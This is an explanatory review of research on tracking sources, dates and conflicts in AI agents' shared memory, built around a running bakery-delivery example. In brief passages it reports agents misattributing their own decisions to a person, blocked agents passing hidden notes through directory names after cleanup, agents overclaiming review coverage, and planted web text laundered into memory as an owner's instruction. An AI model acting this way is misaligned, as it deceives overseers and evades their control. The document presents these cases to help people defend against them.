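*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measures how naming a source changes a model's choice between two conflicting values. The study used fictional people, buildings and organizations from an existing dataset, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. It attributed each value to an invented source and compared each model's answer probabilities with and without the attribution. The 13 open models generally favored government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

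Schuster and colleagues found that repetition reversed the models' preference for a government's value over a social media user's. Including the user's table twice in the prompt shifted preference toward the user's value by 30.0 points on average, although the repetition added no evidence. Two separate tables from two different users shifted it by 33.9 points. Printing the table once with both users named in its heading provided the same evidence as the two separate tables but shifted preference by only 6.2 points, so the models were mostly responding to the repeated text. An instruction to assess credibility and disregard repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference.

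The wholesaler's prompt would have this problem on 12 March if it listed Oak Street twice, once from the owner and once from the directory. Printing the address once with both sources beneath it avoids the repetition without losing information.

*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting summaries, measurements and tool outputs, and found that they followed the more recent evidence more consistently than explicit information about reliability. Forecasts from external tools could also have a disproportionate influence when they contradicted direct evidence. If an agent looks up a directory listing on 12 March and its memory shows only that date, an outdated address in the listing would have an advantage both because it came from a tool and because it looks like the most recent evidence.

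Models that use dates may still fail to check them. *Put the World Back* (2026) tested this with series of dated news events. GLM-5.3-Flash answered 52% of the questions correctly with the right dates and 12% with no dates, so it relied on them. When the researchers attached the real dates to the wrong events, accuracy fell to 32%, and the model noticed the mismatch in only about a third of the runs. The software that stores or retrieves a claim should therefore check that its dates make sense, for example by flagging an end date earlier than the start date.

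### Labels for what a claim permits

The more capable commercial models have the same difficulty with sources when they have to act. Zhan and colleagues tested this with AuthMem-Bench's pairs, in which the user states a claim in one version and a tool or the assistant supplies it in the other. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a single memory and a request missing a detail that the model could get only from that memory. The test required the model to use the detail if the user had stated the claim and prohibited using it otherwise.

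| What the memory contained | Prohibited actions taken | Required actions taken | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% | −0.9 |
| The same, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% | −0.1 |
| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% | 13.1 |
| The claim without its source, plus a label | 5.8% | 53.9% | 48.1 |
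| The claim with its source in the sentence, plus a label | 2.7% | 53.9% | 51.2 |

The difference in the last column shows whether a model distinguished the two cases. The general warning nearly halved both the prohibited and the required actions, so it made the models more hesitant but no more selective. Naming the source in the sentence helped somewhat, but with "A third-party report says that the user's home city is Asterhaven" in memory, a model could still enter Asterhaven in the user's profile.

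The labels were "Authorized", "Attested" and "Unendorsed", and the prompt explained what each allowed. For example, an unendorsed claim could serve as evidence, but it could not supply a detail for a protected action without the user's confirmation. These explanations probably account for much of the labels' advantage over sources described in prose, because the model only has to apply a stated rule. When the source is in prose, the model has to pick out the phrase "third-party report", infer that such a report doesn't express the user's wishes, and apply that conclusion to the action. A label also has the same form and position in every memory, while "according to", "reportedly" and "the tool returned" are easy to overlook.

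The comparison does not separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the explanation that came with them. The prompts that gave sources in prose had only a general instruction to use memory as far as its wording allowed. The same explanation might have made prose more effective, but nobody tested that combination. The lesson for developers is to supply both the label and its meaning.

The benefit also varied by model. With the source and the label, GPT-5.5 took 0.9% of the prohibited actions, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini took 13.4%. For an action such as changing a delivery address, a program can read the same label and block the call until somebody confirms it, so the result does not depend on whether the model complies.

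The full pipeline generated its own labels instead of being given the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro first condensed each conversation into notes. For each note, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message that most directly supported it, and a program converted the sender's role into a label. The labels matched the reference for 98.7% of 4,453 notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then handled the later request with the labeled notes in its prompt.

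| | Prohibited actions taken | Required actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Notes without labels | 59 of 350 (16.9%) | 139 of 350 (39.7%) |
| Notes with predicted labels | 0 of 350 (0.0%) | 140 of 350 (40.0%) |

The initial rate was lower than in the controlled test mainly because the consolidation step had dropped most of the claims that lacked the user's backing. Of the 139 it kept, 59 (42.4%) led to a prohibited action. Zhan and colleagues used some of the 350 pairs to choose the models. On the 70 pairs they had set aside, labels reduced prohibited actions from 10 to 0. This is encouraging, but a true error rate of about 4% could still produce no errors in 70 cases.

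Labels can't restore claims that were never saved to memory. The consolidator kept only 256 of the 350 claims that the user had stated directly, so the agent could not use the other 94. A label also doesn't show whether a claim is still true. The owner's message of 3 March might be correctly labeled "Authorized" and still give the wrong address for flour. Labels also depend on a sensible policy, so the wholesaler would still need its separate rule for drivers.

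### Two ways to show the bakery's claims

A program that copies only sentences, with the arrival date where the search happens to return one, might produce this prompt on 12 March:

```
Relevant memories:
- The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street.
- The bakery is at 9 Pine Street.
- The bakery's address is 14 Oak Street. (12 March)
```

Oak Street appears twice and comes last. The only date is for the lookup of a listing that nobody has edited since 2025. A model that favors any of repetition, recency or the last statement would choose Oak Street, and the prompt includes no source that would give it reason to choose differently.

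A better version has the same three claims:

```
Today is 12 March. Task: choose the address for tomorrow's delivery.

The model should use a claim labeled INSTRUCTION unless a newer claim disputes it. It should confirm a claim labeled REPORT with the bakery before acting on it. It may mention a claim labeled BACKGROUND, but should never set an address from it.

Delivery address, Miller & Daughters Bakery: DISPUTED

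9 Pine Street
  REPORT | driver, who saw the shop there | recorded 10 March
  Valid from 1 March, according to the shop assistant

14 Oak Street
  INSTRUCTION | owner's message of 3 March | purpose not stated
  BACKGROUND | web directory, last edited 2025 | recorded 12 March
```

The prompt lists each address once, with its sources beneath it. It gives the date of the move separately from the date the memory recorded it, and names the shop assistant as the source for the move. The labels show what the agent may do with each claim, and the word "disputed" lets the model see the conflict recorded in the database. Under these rules, the agent should have somebody call the bakery before the van leaves.

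This format combines findings from several experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is also longer, so it makes sense to include only claims that are relevant to the task. After the owner's message of 15 March, a prompt about a delivery would need only the Pine Street address, with the driver as the source of the house number and the owner as the source of the instruction. The invoice address could be left out until somebody prepares an invoice.

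Software should fill in this template from the stored fields. Having a model write it adds another step where an attribution such as "according to the shop assistant" can be lost.

### A test that changes only the source or the date

A developer can test whether the model uses these fields by changing one of them and leaving the rest of the prompt alone. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes such a test, called TrustSwap. A model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a reliability label. The test swaps the "high" and "low" labels but keeps every text and source name the same. Because the model always chooses its most probable output, any difference between its answers before and after the swap comes from the labels.

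The developer has to decide beforehand what a change ought to do. In one TrustSwap example, the model became less confident and requested more evidence after the swap, as intended. It also changed its verdict on the claim, which the test counts as an error. For the wholesaler's agent, the cases could look like this:

| Starting prompt | Single change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The driver saw the bakery on Oak Street on 5 February and on Pine Street on 10 March | Exchange the two dates | The answer changes from Pine Street to Oak Street |
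| The owner wants goods sent to Pine Street | Name the web directory as the source and adjust the label | The agent asks for confirmation instead of sending the van |
| The driver's two sightings | Reverse their order in the prompt | No change |
| The driver's two sightings | Print the Oak Street sighting twice | No change |
| The driver's two sightings | Give the Oak Street sighting a later record date | No change |

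The cases with no expected change are necessary because a model that reacts to every edit would pass the others. A model that never uses dates or sources would pass these cases and fail the others. The share of meaningful changes that had the expected effect should be close to 100%, and the share of irrelevant changes that altered the answer should be close to zero. If the model's output varies from run to run, the developer should also repeat the unchanged prompt several times to see how often the answer changes by chance.

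Invented names and addresses work best because a model can answer questions about real events correctly without using the memory. In *Put the World Back*, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly answered 43% of the questions about news events without any dates, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, probably because it already knew about the events.

Asking the model which source it trusts cannot replace the test. Schuster and colleagues compared the two approaches in 195 combinations of models and source types, and in 38 of them the model named one source as more credible but favored the other when it had to choose between their claims. An agent could likewise explain that the listing is old and still send the van to Oak Street, so the test should record the address in the agent's tool call as well as its written answer.

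If the model fails when the dates change, software can choose the current claim and leave superseded ones out of the prompt. If it fails when the source changes, a program can check the source label before letting the agent change an address.

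## Passing claims between agents that share a memory

In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes reading an AI agent's reasoning as it worked and finding a line close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Philip Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had recorded the decision under Ward's name instead of its own in the document store that Ward's agents share. The agent relying on it could not tell where it came from, but corrected the document once Ward objected. This has happened a few times. Ward noticed only by chance, so nobody knows how many other invented decisions the store contains.

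Ward says the danger arises because agents defer to people. An agent might question an ordinary note that looks wrong but accept the same note with a person's name on it. One person's account can't show how common this is, though it fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that models sometimes record an assistant's unanswered proposal as the user's decision.

When several agents write to one store, the agent that writes down a claim is often not the one who originally made it. Recording which agent wrote the claim would have identified the earlier agent, but it would not have shown that Ward never said it. To prevent such misattribution, software could accept "decided by Ward" only with a link to a message from Ward's own account, and otherwise attribute the claim to the agent that wrote it.

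Repetition also becomes harder to interpret. Suppose the wholesaler has separate agents for customer records, routes and invoices. The records agent copies Oak Street from the web directory, the route agent reads that claim and writes its own note, and the invoice agent repeats the note. The store now has three claims from three writers, but only one listing behind them, as with directories that copy each other. If roots(*c*) is the set of original messages and documents behind claim *c*, and *c*₁ to *c*ₖ all give the value *v*, a better count is

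support(*v*) = |roots(*c*₁) ∪ … ∪ roots(*c*ₖ)|,

which is 1 for Oak Street. A note with no link to an original adds nothing to the count.

Agents may also pass claims outside the official memory. Ward cites an OpenAI incident report in which blocked agents left notes for each other as files in a shared store. After a cleanup removed the files, the notes reappeared in directory names, which have no provenance field.

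### Where a conflict disappears in delegated work

A lead agent often divides a large task among workers, each with its own context window, and combines their reports. If one worker reads the driver's message and another reads the directory, neither has both addresses.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, measured the effect on 11 document-review tasks from the legal AI company Harvey. They planted 73 conflicts by changing a recurring figure in some documents and leaving it unchanged in others. Agents had to write a report on problems in the documents. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice under three arrangements, with about the same spending. In the first, one agent worked alone. In the second, a lead agent could choose whether to delegate. In the third, the lead agent had to delegate and could not read the documents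 itself.

| Share of conflicts | One agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both claims | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both claims reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both claims appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict correctly | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

When agents had to delegate, they found more of the evidence but detected fewer conflicts. The largest loss came when workers reported to the lead. In 301 cases, the workers had collectively read both claims, but their reports included both in only 106 (35.2%). A single agent also overlooked most conflicts, but it still had both claims when it wrote its report.

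The result depended on whether the same worker had read both claims. The last column shows how a single agent did on the same cases.

| With required delegation | Cases | Reports omitted at least one claim | Conflict flagged | Flagged by a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both claims | 111 | 50.5% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them | 190 | 73.2% | 10.0% | 18.9% |

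A worker that reads two different revenue figures for the same year can notice and report the discrepancy, but one that reads only one of the figures has little reason to include it in a summary. Even when both claims reached the lead, it flagged 52 of the 72 conflicts that came from a single contributor but only 6 of the 35 that came from different ones. The single contributor had probably pointed out many of those discrepancies already, whereas the lead had to find the others by comparing separate reports.

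Detection fell slightly overall, from 71 to 58 of 438 cases, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better with required delegation than alone. The loss at the handoff is much larger and occurred with all three models. The comparison between one worker and two is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign claims to workers. Conflicts that one worker read in full may have been easier to detect, as the single agent's results also suggest.

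Optional delegation did best, but both GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers rarely reported both claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 delegated in every run, and its detection rate rose from 15.8% when it worked alone to 30.1%. Its lead agent could read documents itself and give workers overlapping assignments. For the wholesaler, this suggests dividing work by customer rather than by document type, so that one worker reads everything about the bakery.

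A lead agent also needs a record of what its workers didn't read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested six models, both with delegation prohibited and with it required. The agents read more of the material when they delegated, but reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading, either claiming full coverage or not disclosing what was left unread.

### What a short handoff leaves out

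A handoff is also a summary, so it can lose sources just as consolidation can, and its length limit is often tighter. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 invented transcripts. Each contained facts that the next agent needed and qualifications such as "not confirmed", "Alex told me this privately" or "for the coordinator only". A judge model scored how well the handoff preserved each item, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully preserved.

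| Model | Qualifications, ordinary handoff | Qualifications, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

The transcripts averaged only 29 words, so the models had little to cut, and they dropped the qualifications. A larger model did no better under the same limit, scoring 0.526. In chains of three handoffs where each agent recalled only part of the previous note, the qualification score fell from the first handoff to the third by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

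The wording of a restriction also affected whether the next agent followed it. When a handoff included a private fact with the advice "use discretion", GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 35 of 48 cases. Disclosures fell to 2 when the handoff explicitly said the fact was confidential, and to 0 when a separate field listed who could receive each fact. But with that field's contents reversed, GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 44 cases. The field's reliability therefore depends on the process that fills it in, and the test with 0 disclosures used correct answers prepared in advance.

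### Settling conflicts when agents write

Agents that read the same conflicting claims may act on different answers. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) therefore count incompatible claims that remain in use without a resolution as a failure, which they call contradiction persistence. They also list provenance collapse, when nobody can trace a claim to its writer, source system or time. Other failures on their list are updates that don't reach every agent and claims that reach agents without permission to see them.

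Their commercial service, MemClaw, stores each memory with the agent that wrote it, its permitted readers and a status, and optionally a subject, an attribute and a value. After MemClaw saves a claim, a background process looks for an older one with the same subject and attribute but a different value. If the attribute can have only one value, the process marks the older claim as outdated and links the newer claim to it. Like P-Mem, MemClaw goes by order of arrival, so the directory's outdated listing would replace the driver's report.

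In a test with 200 pairs of conflicting claims, MemClaw resolved all 90 pairs in which it had accepted both claims. In most of the other 110, a filter for near-duplicates had rejected at least one claim before the conflict check ran. The filter compares wording, so it can treat "The bakery is at 14 Oak Street" and "The bakery is at 9 Pine Street" as duplicates. If it rejects the newer claim, the old address stays active and the store has no record of a conflict. The filter could also reject a second driver's independent report that confirms the first. Some of the rejections in the test happened because the test sentences were repetitive. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking structured values for conflicts before running the filter, or making the filter less strict for claims that have such values.

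In MemClaw's provenance test, a program followed 50 chains of four linked memories back to their origin and found every link and writer correct. The program had supplied the links itself, so the result shows that the service preserves links but doesn't show whether agents record the right ones. Ward's invented decision would also have passed a check of the writer's identity. The company evaluated its own product and didn't compare it with another system.

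The test also found that an agent could open another group's memory if it had the identifier. The company fixed this the next day, and a repeat test found no such access. Agents pass identifiers to each other when they hand off claims with sources, so the store has to check permissions each time an agent opens an original.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LatticeMind*, also settle conflicts when agents write to memory, but they compare evidence before dates. They argue that a vote or debate produces only an answer, so the next agent with the same question has to settle the conflict again. LatticeMind marks each item as proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded, and keeps the losing claims. Fixed rules detect conflicts such as overlapping bookings, and a model handles those that require judgment. For software projects, LatticeMind scores claims by type of evidence, giving 100 to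 a code change with a recorded commit, 12 to a person's note and 4 to an observation marked as stale. If the scores tie, the newer claim wins, and a model decides only if that doesn't settle the conflict.

In the main test, three agents each read one of three conflicting sources with neutral names such as "Source A". LatticeMind answered 97% of 75 questions correctly, compared with 63% for one agent reading all three sources, 61% for a majority vote and 45% for a debate. In another test with 50 questions, removing the model that settles conflicts lowered accuracy from 96% to 82%.

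That is strong evidence for settling conflicts that have a right answer, at least with Qwen3-Max, the one model tested. LatticeMind judged each source by signs in its text, including how the source described itself, so a directory that called itself official might gain an advantage. Results were weaker on a replay of real software changes, where LatticeMind's version for software projects scored 51% and a simple summary scored 61%. Like Graphiti, LatticeMind can't make a superseded item current again.

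### Passing the conflict on

Volkov, Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, make the opposite choice. Agents may work separately and combine their stores later, and StateFuse merges two stores by keeping every entry from both:

merge(*O*₁, *O*₂) = *O*₁ ∪ *O*₂.

The result is the same whichever agent's entries arrive first. If one agent recorded a deadline of 25 March and another 26 March, the program creates a conflict record that lists both. An agent can choose a date for its own task or decline to choose, but it can't change the stored claims.

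On 282 questions with conflicting facts, StateFuse and a store that overwrote old values both answered 97.5% correctly, because the latest fact was usually right. When StateFuse declined to choose in close cases, accuracy fell to 64.9% and the share of wrong answers fell from 2.5% to 2.1%, so it lost about 92 correct answers to avoid one mistake. StateFuse did help in 50 simulated tasks where the agent could check a disputed claim before acting. Agents that saw the conflict and could decline to choose succeeded every time, compared with 60% for agents that saw only the latest value. Agents given a plain list of all the values did as well as those using StateFuse, so the advantage came from keeping the conflict visible and checking it.

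StateFuse also lets an agent withdraw a claim without knowing the identifier of every copy. Each claim has its own identifier and a second one that it shares with every claim that has the same subject, attribute and value. Withdrawing by the shared identifier removes all matching claims, including copies that arrive later. This is useful if 9 Pine Street was never a real address. But if one driver went to the wrong shop, it would also remove the owner's independent statement of the same address. An agent correcting one source should withdraw only that source's claim.

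Both designs keep the losing claim, so they mainly differ in what the next agent sees by default. Settling a conflict on arrival makes sense when a fixed rule clearly covers it, as when a customer corrects their own message. Otherwise, the agent that writes a claim is often badly placed to decide, because it may have read only part of the evidence. It can pass on both claims and leave the choice to an agent that can check them.

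### Warning the next agent

A simpler measure is to warn each agent that another agent wrote the note it is reading. Shub Argha of the company Arcade.dev tested such warnings and reports in a conference talk abstract, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, that they reduced one class of context contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The abstract doesn't define contamination or give the models, the number of trials or the method, so the figures can't be compared with those from other tests. It also doesn't report whether the warnings made agents ignore correct notes, as a general warning did in Zhan and colleagues' experiment.

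Even if the reported reduction is accurate, a third of the cases remained. AAIF calls the reduction a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". Argha combines the warning with a record of who wrote a note and when, a risk rating for each write, and links to the file versions that existed at the time. If a file has since changed, software can flag the note as possibly stale. Argha also proposes returning this information with the content in every tool response, so agents don't have to request it separately.

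### A handoff that carries both claims

On 12 March, an agent that has read the drivers' messages and the web directory could send this to the agent that plans routes:

```
From: records agent, 12 March, 18:10
To: route agent
Task: choose the address for tomorrow's delivery
Read: drivers' messages since 1 March; web directory
Not read: messages from the owner

Miller & Daughters Bakery, delivery address: CONFLICT, OPEN

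A. 9 Pine Street
   Said by: driver, who saw the shop there
   Original: drivers' app, message 4471, 10 March
   Valid from: 1 March, according to the shop assistant
   Use: confirm with the bakery before acting

B. 14 Oak Street
   Said by: web directory, last edited 2025
   Original: saved page 88, looked up 12 March
   Valid from: unknown
   Use: background only

Decided by a person: nothing
Records agent's own view: A is probably current
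```

The route agent can see from the "not read" line that it should look for the owner's message before relying on either address. The records agent's opinion has a separate line, so a later agent is less likely to mistake it for evidence. The "Decided by a person" line always appears, even when the entry is "nothing", and software should reject any other entry on that line that doesn't link to the person's message. A length limit should apply only to free text, because a model short of space might otherwise drop the sources.

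If the route agent passes the claims on, it should copy the source entries unchanged and add itself as a sender. The next agent can then see that the handoff contains one report from a driver, however many agents have repeated it.

The format can't help if neither worker knows there is a conflict. To catch those cases, workers can save every address, date and amount they find to the shared store, even those that look unremarkable. A program can then compare values for the same subject and attribute and add any differences to the lead's handoff. This takes more storage and depends on workers using the same attribute names. It is also untested, although Zhang and colleagues suggest structured reports as a next step.

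A developer can test the whole arrangement as they did, by planting pairs of conflicting values in documents and sending the two values in each pair to different workers. The developer can then find which step needs repair by counting how many pairs survive in the workers' reports, the lead's prompt and the final answer.

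## Tracing an answer to its sources, and correcting or erasing them

On 13 March, a van takes the bakery's flour to 14 Oak Street and returns without delivering it. The agent's memory contained the driver's report about Pine Street, so the manager wants to know why the agent chose the old address. An audit follows the stored links backward from the action to the people who supplied the information. If a source later turns out to be wrong, the same links lead forward to everything that depended on it.

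### From the delivery back to the driver

The audit takes four steps.

1. The delivery system's log contains the agent's tool call, which set the address to 14 Oak Street at 18:40 on 12 March, and the number of the model call that produced it.
2. The saved prompt for that model call contains three claims, two for Oak Street and one for Pine Street.
3. Each claim's identifier leads to its stored record, in the version that was current at 18:40.
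4. The records lead to the passages and speakers. The Pine Street claim came from message 4471, in which the driver described the shop he had seen and passed on the assistant's date. The Oak Street claims came from the owner's message of 3 March and the directory's listing.

The prompt therefore included the right address, but the model didn't use it. Two earlier vans also went to Oak Street after the move, for different reasons.

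| | Van of 5 March | Van of 11 March | Van of 13 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's report in the message log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pine Street claim in the store | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claim in the search results | No | No | Yes |
| Claim in the finished prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Where to look for the fault | Nobody had told the agent | Search | The model or its instructions |

An as-of query fills in the second row. The third row needs its own log, because rerunning the old search may give a different result. The store has gained claims since then, and the developer may have changed the ranking. The log can hold just the query and the identifiers of the results, in order.

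The same rows reveal two other faults. If the message log contains the report but the store has no claim from it, the extraction model missed it. If the claim is in the search results but not in the prompt, the program that builds the prompt left it out.

### The source an agent names may not be the cause

Suppose the agent had explained its choice with "Sent to Oak Street, as the owner asked." The owner's message was in the prompt and did give that address, but this doesn't establish that the agent chose the address because of the message. In their June 2026 survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues call such a link "declared", because the agent reported it itself, and consider it the weakest kind. A link is "instrumented" if software logged it during the run, and "inferred" if a person or a model worked it out afterward. Whether a claim changed the decision usually has to be inferred.

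One way to find out is to remove a claim from the saved prompt and run the model again. The results might look like this:

| Claims in the prompt | Address chosen |
|---|---|
| All three | 14 Oak Street |
| Without the owner's message | 14 Oak Street |
| Without the directory's listing | 9 Pine Street |

In this invented case, the outdated listing tipped the decision, although the agent named the owner. If instead either Oak Street claim alone had been enough for the model to choose that address, removing one at a time would have changed nothing, and an investigator might have wrongly concluded that neither mattered. Removing both would have revealed their joint effect, so it is worth testing groups of claims that support the same answer.

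These tests are best done soon after the event. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* that a company can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the same prompt may later produce a different answer even at the most predictable setting. Saving the original output at least keeps a record of what the agent did.

Because of this distinction, the survey recommends spending money on the ability to replay a run, and on people who check whether the evidence supports the claims, rather than on recording every token. An ordinary log of each step already records which items a model call used and produced. Recording every token would take much more space and still not show which claim changed the decision.

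### How often the writing step is at fault

Auditing enough errors can show a developer which part of a memory needs repair. Qin and Lu audited P-Mem on their longest stream, where 18,332 facts led to 18,306 writes. The facts followed fixed templates, so a program could work out the correct value for every key and compare it with the store. The store held the current value for 99% of the 8,445 keys. But for 13.0% of the 5,321 keys whose value had changed, an outdated value also remained active in another cell.

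The analysis covered 29 wrong answers to questions about single facts, across all three stream lengths. In 27 of them, the store held the correct value, but the reading step failed to produce it. In the other 2, the correct value was missing from every active cell, so a better extraction model would have fixed at most those 2 errors.

The proportion is probably different for ordinary conversations, where P-Mem's extraction model often missed facts altogether. The audit also relied on knowing the correct state of the memory, and didn't test whether someone could find the fault from provenance alone. A wholesaler could run a similar audit on a small scale by calling customers after failed deliveries, then checking whether the right address was in the store, the search results and the prompt.

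### Finding everything that rested on a source

Now suppose the driver writes "Sorry, wrong bakery." By then, the agent may have used his report to assign the bakery to the south depot, plan Tuesday's route and print a delivery note. If *F* is the set of withdrawn sources, the affected set is

*C*(*F*) = *F* ∪ {*v* : a chain of "derived from" links leads from a member of *F* to *v*}.

Searching for similar text is a poor substitute for following the links. It would miss the note "Start Tuesday's route at the south depot", which contains neither the bakery's name nor its address. A check for contradictions would miss the note too, because "wrong bakery" doesn't contradict a statement about a depot.

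### Doyle's truth maintenance

Deleting the whole affected set could wrongly remove claims that have another source. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a system, a forerunner of de Kleer's, that avoids this. Each claim is a node, and each of its justifications lists the nodes that together support it. A claim is IN (currently accepted) if at least one of its justifications holds, and OUT otherwise.

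| Claim | Justifications | After the driver's withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| A. The bakery is at 9 Pine Street | The driver's report | OUT |
| B. The south depot serves the bakery | Claim A | OUT |
| C. The bakery is still in business | Claim A, or the owner's order of 12 March | IN |

The driver's report had supported claim C because he saw the shop open. Without that report, the owner's order is still enough to keep claim C. Claim B had no other support, so it is removed along with claim A.

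*Truth-Maintenance Procedure* outlines the algorithm that produces this result. The program lists the changed node and everything that depends on it, then looks for a "well-founded" justification for each, meaning one whose support does not lead back to the node itself. If it finds none, it marks the node OUT. Without this rule, an answer that the agent had based on claim A and then stored could keep claim A IN after the driver had withdrawn his report.

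The program keeps OUT claims and their justifications. If the driver writes again to say it was the right bakery after all, claims A and B can become IN without anyone deriving them again.

This only works if the store records how-provenance, which shows whether a claim needs all of its sources or just one. If the store only lists each claim's parents, a program that withdraws a claim when it loses any parent would withdraw C unnecessarily, while a program that keeps a claim as long as one parent remains might keep a delivery note that needed both sources. Like de Kleer's system, the method also needs exact justifications, but in an agent's memory a language model usually has to infer them.

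### What recorded dependencies are worth

The clearest measurement of forward tracing comes from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, which tested agents that publish software, research data and manufactured parts. In one example, a software library depends on an AI model signed with a digital key. The agent checks the library, the model and the key, and its memory records that all three passed. Many sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent's memory still contains "passed verification", which was true when it was recorded.

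The paper's system, Tether, stores each result with the exact versions of the things it depended on. Before the agent reads a "passed" result, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything the result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the agent sees the result as unsettled and can check again.

| Memory | Published items that would fail because of something they depended on | Checks per request |
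|---|---|---|
| No memory, everything checked | 0% | 4.05 |
| Facts without dependencies | 61.9% | 1.08 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 2.01 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 3.35 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 2.54 |

The memory without dependencies failed more often the further an item was from the fault. The agent published 55% of the failing items one step away and 71% of those three or more steps away. Mentioning the fault in the prompt reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. When the memory wrongly listed items as passing and the agent didn't check them before deciding, the agent published 98% (645 of 657) if the prompt didn't mention the fault and 63% (199 of 318) if it did.

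The links worked best when software used them to change what the agent saw. When the agent instead received the records behind each result and had to draw its own conclusion, it published 2.6% of the failing items.

The conversations were simulated, and in the main test the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the check. Tether's failure rate rose to 9.4% when the dependencies arrived in an earlier session and to 22.1% when they arrived in a later one. Missing links account for nearly all of this. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items whose chain was complete and 40 of 81 whose chain had a gap. The wholesaler's agent would have the same problem if it planned a route on Monday and learned only on Thursday which address the plan had used.

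### Repairing what depended on the source

Once a program has found the affected claims, it can withdraw them before trying to repair any. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, recommend this order because an agent could otherwise use an old summary while its replacement is being prepared. Their system then rebuilds claims from the remaining sources, and restores a rebuilt claim only if it passes a check and everything it depends on has also been restored.

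Repair has a cost, so the system also chooses what to rebuild. If *wᵢ* is the value of item *i*, *cᵢ* the cost of repairing it, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the system selects it and 0 otherwise, it maximizes

Σ (*wᵢ* − λ*cᵢ*)*xᵢ*, with *xᵢ* ≤ *xⱼ* whenever *i* needs *j*.

A larger λ gives more weight to saving work. The condition prevents the system from selecting a route plan without the address it needs. In tests on records of tool use and long tasks, selecting this way achieved over 90% of the repairs that trying everything would have, with 57% to 76% of the work.

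Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Graphiti, left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available after a deletion, correction or change of tools. *MEMOREPAIR* left 0% available, but this follows from its design, because it withdraws everything the links lead to and the test supplied all the links. One missing link can hide a summary and everything the agent later derived from it. When 1% of the links were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when 5% were missing, 61.8% did.

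A model can look for unrecorded dependencies. *TRACE* (2026) uses one model step to propose pairs in which a later observation might undermine an earlier statement, and another to check each pair against the original observations. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a travel recommendation, but a general chat about trains doesn't. According to the paper, the two steps together aren't guaranteed to find every dependency.

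Tracing should continue past the memory to the agent's actions. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks derived beliefs as revoked and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. It logs an obligation to undo each reversible action and records the effects of irreversible ones as "leaked". The wholesaler can call back a van that is still on the road, but can only send a follow-up to an email that the bakery has already read. The developer decides in advance which tools count as reversible, so the system wouldn't notice that an order had since become final. A program checked about 5.5 million possible states of a small version of *MemTX* for gaps in the repair rules and found one bug in the repair process, which the researchers kept as a test case.

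The benefits of forward tracing are less clear for ordinary question answering. On 300 test questions, *PACMI* gave 3 wrong answers with its propagation step and 11 without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. People supplied the dependency links, so the test didn't measure whether an agent could record them.

### What nobody has measured yet

Most of the benefits that the survey attributes to audits have yet to be demonstrated. It argues that a good record should help people assign responsibility, find faults faster and recover from them. This is plausible, since the three vans in the table above would be hard to tell apart without logs. But none of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalog covers the whole chain from evidence and memory to actions and repair, and none scores whether provenance helped to repair a failure.

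Such a benchmark would be hard to build. To measure the share of real dependencies that a log contains, researchers need to know which ones are missing, which in practice means running agents in a setting that records everything. People may also reasonably disagree about which links are correct. One person might count the owner's message as a cause of the Oak Street delivery because it was in the prompt, and another might not because removing it changed nothing. The survey suggests accepting several defensible answers, or scoring each link separately and giving less weight to the disputed ones.

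### Forged sources and planted claims

Authority laundering, in which a claim planted on a web page ends up in memory as the user's own, can also attribute claims to other people. For example, a web page might state that the bakery's owner wants all deliveries sent to a new warehouse. If the extraction model fills in the "speaker" field from the text alone, the memory will attribute to the owner an instruction she never gave.

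The safeguard against invented decisions like the one in Ward's store also works here. Software accepts the owner as the speaker only if the message came from her own account. A digital signature gives stronger evidence that a message came from a particular account, but the account's holder may be mistaken, or someone else may have sent the message from a stolen phone.

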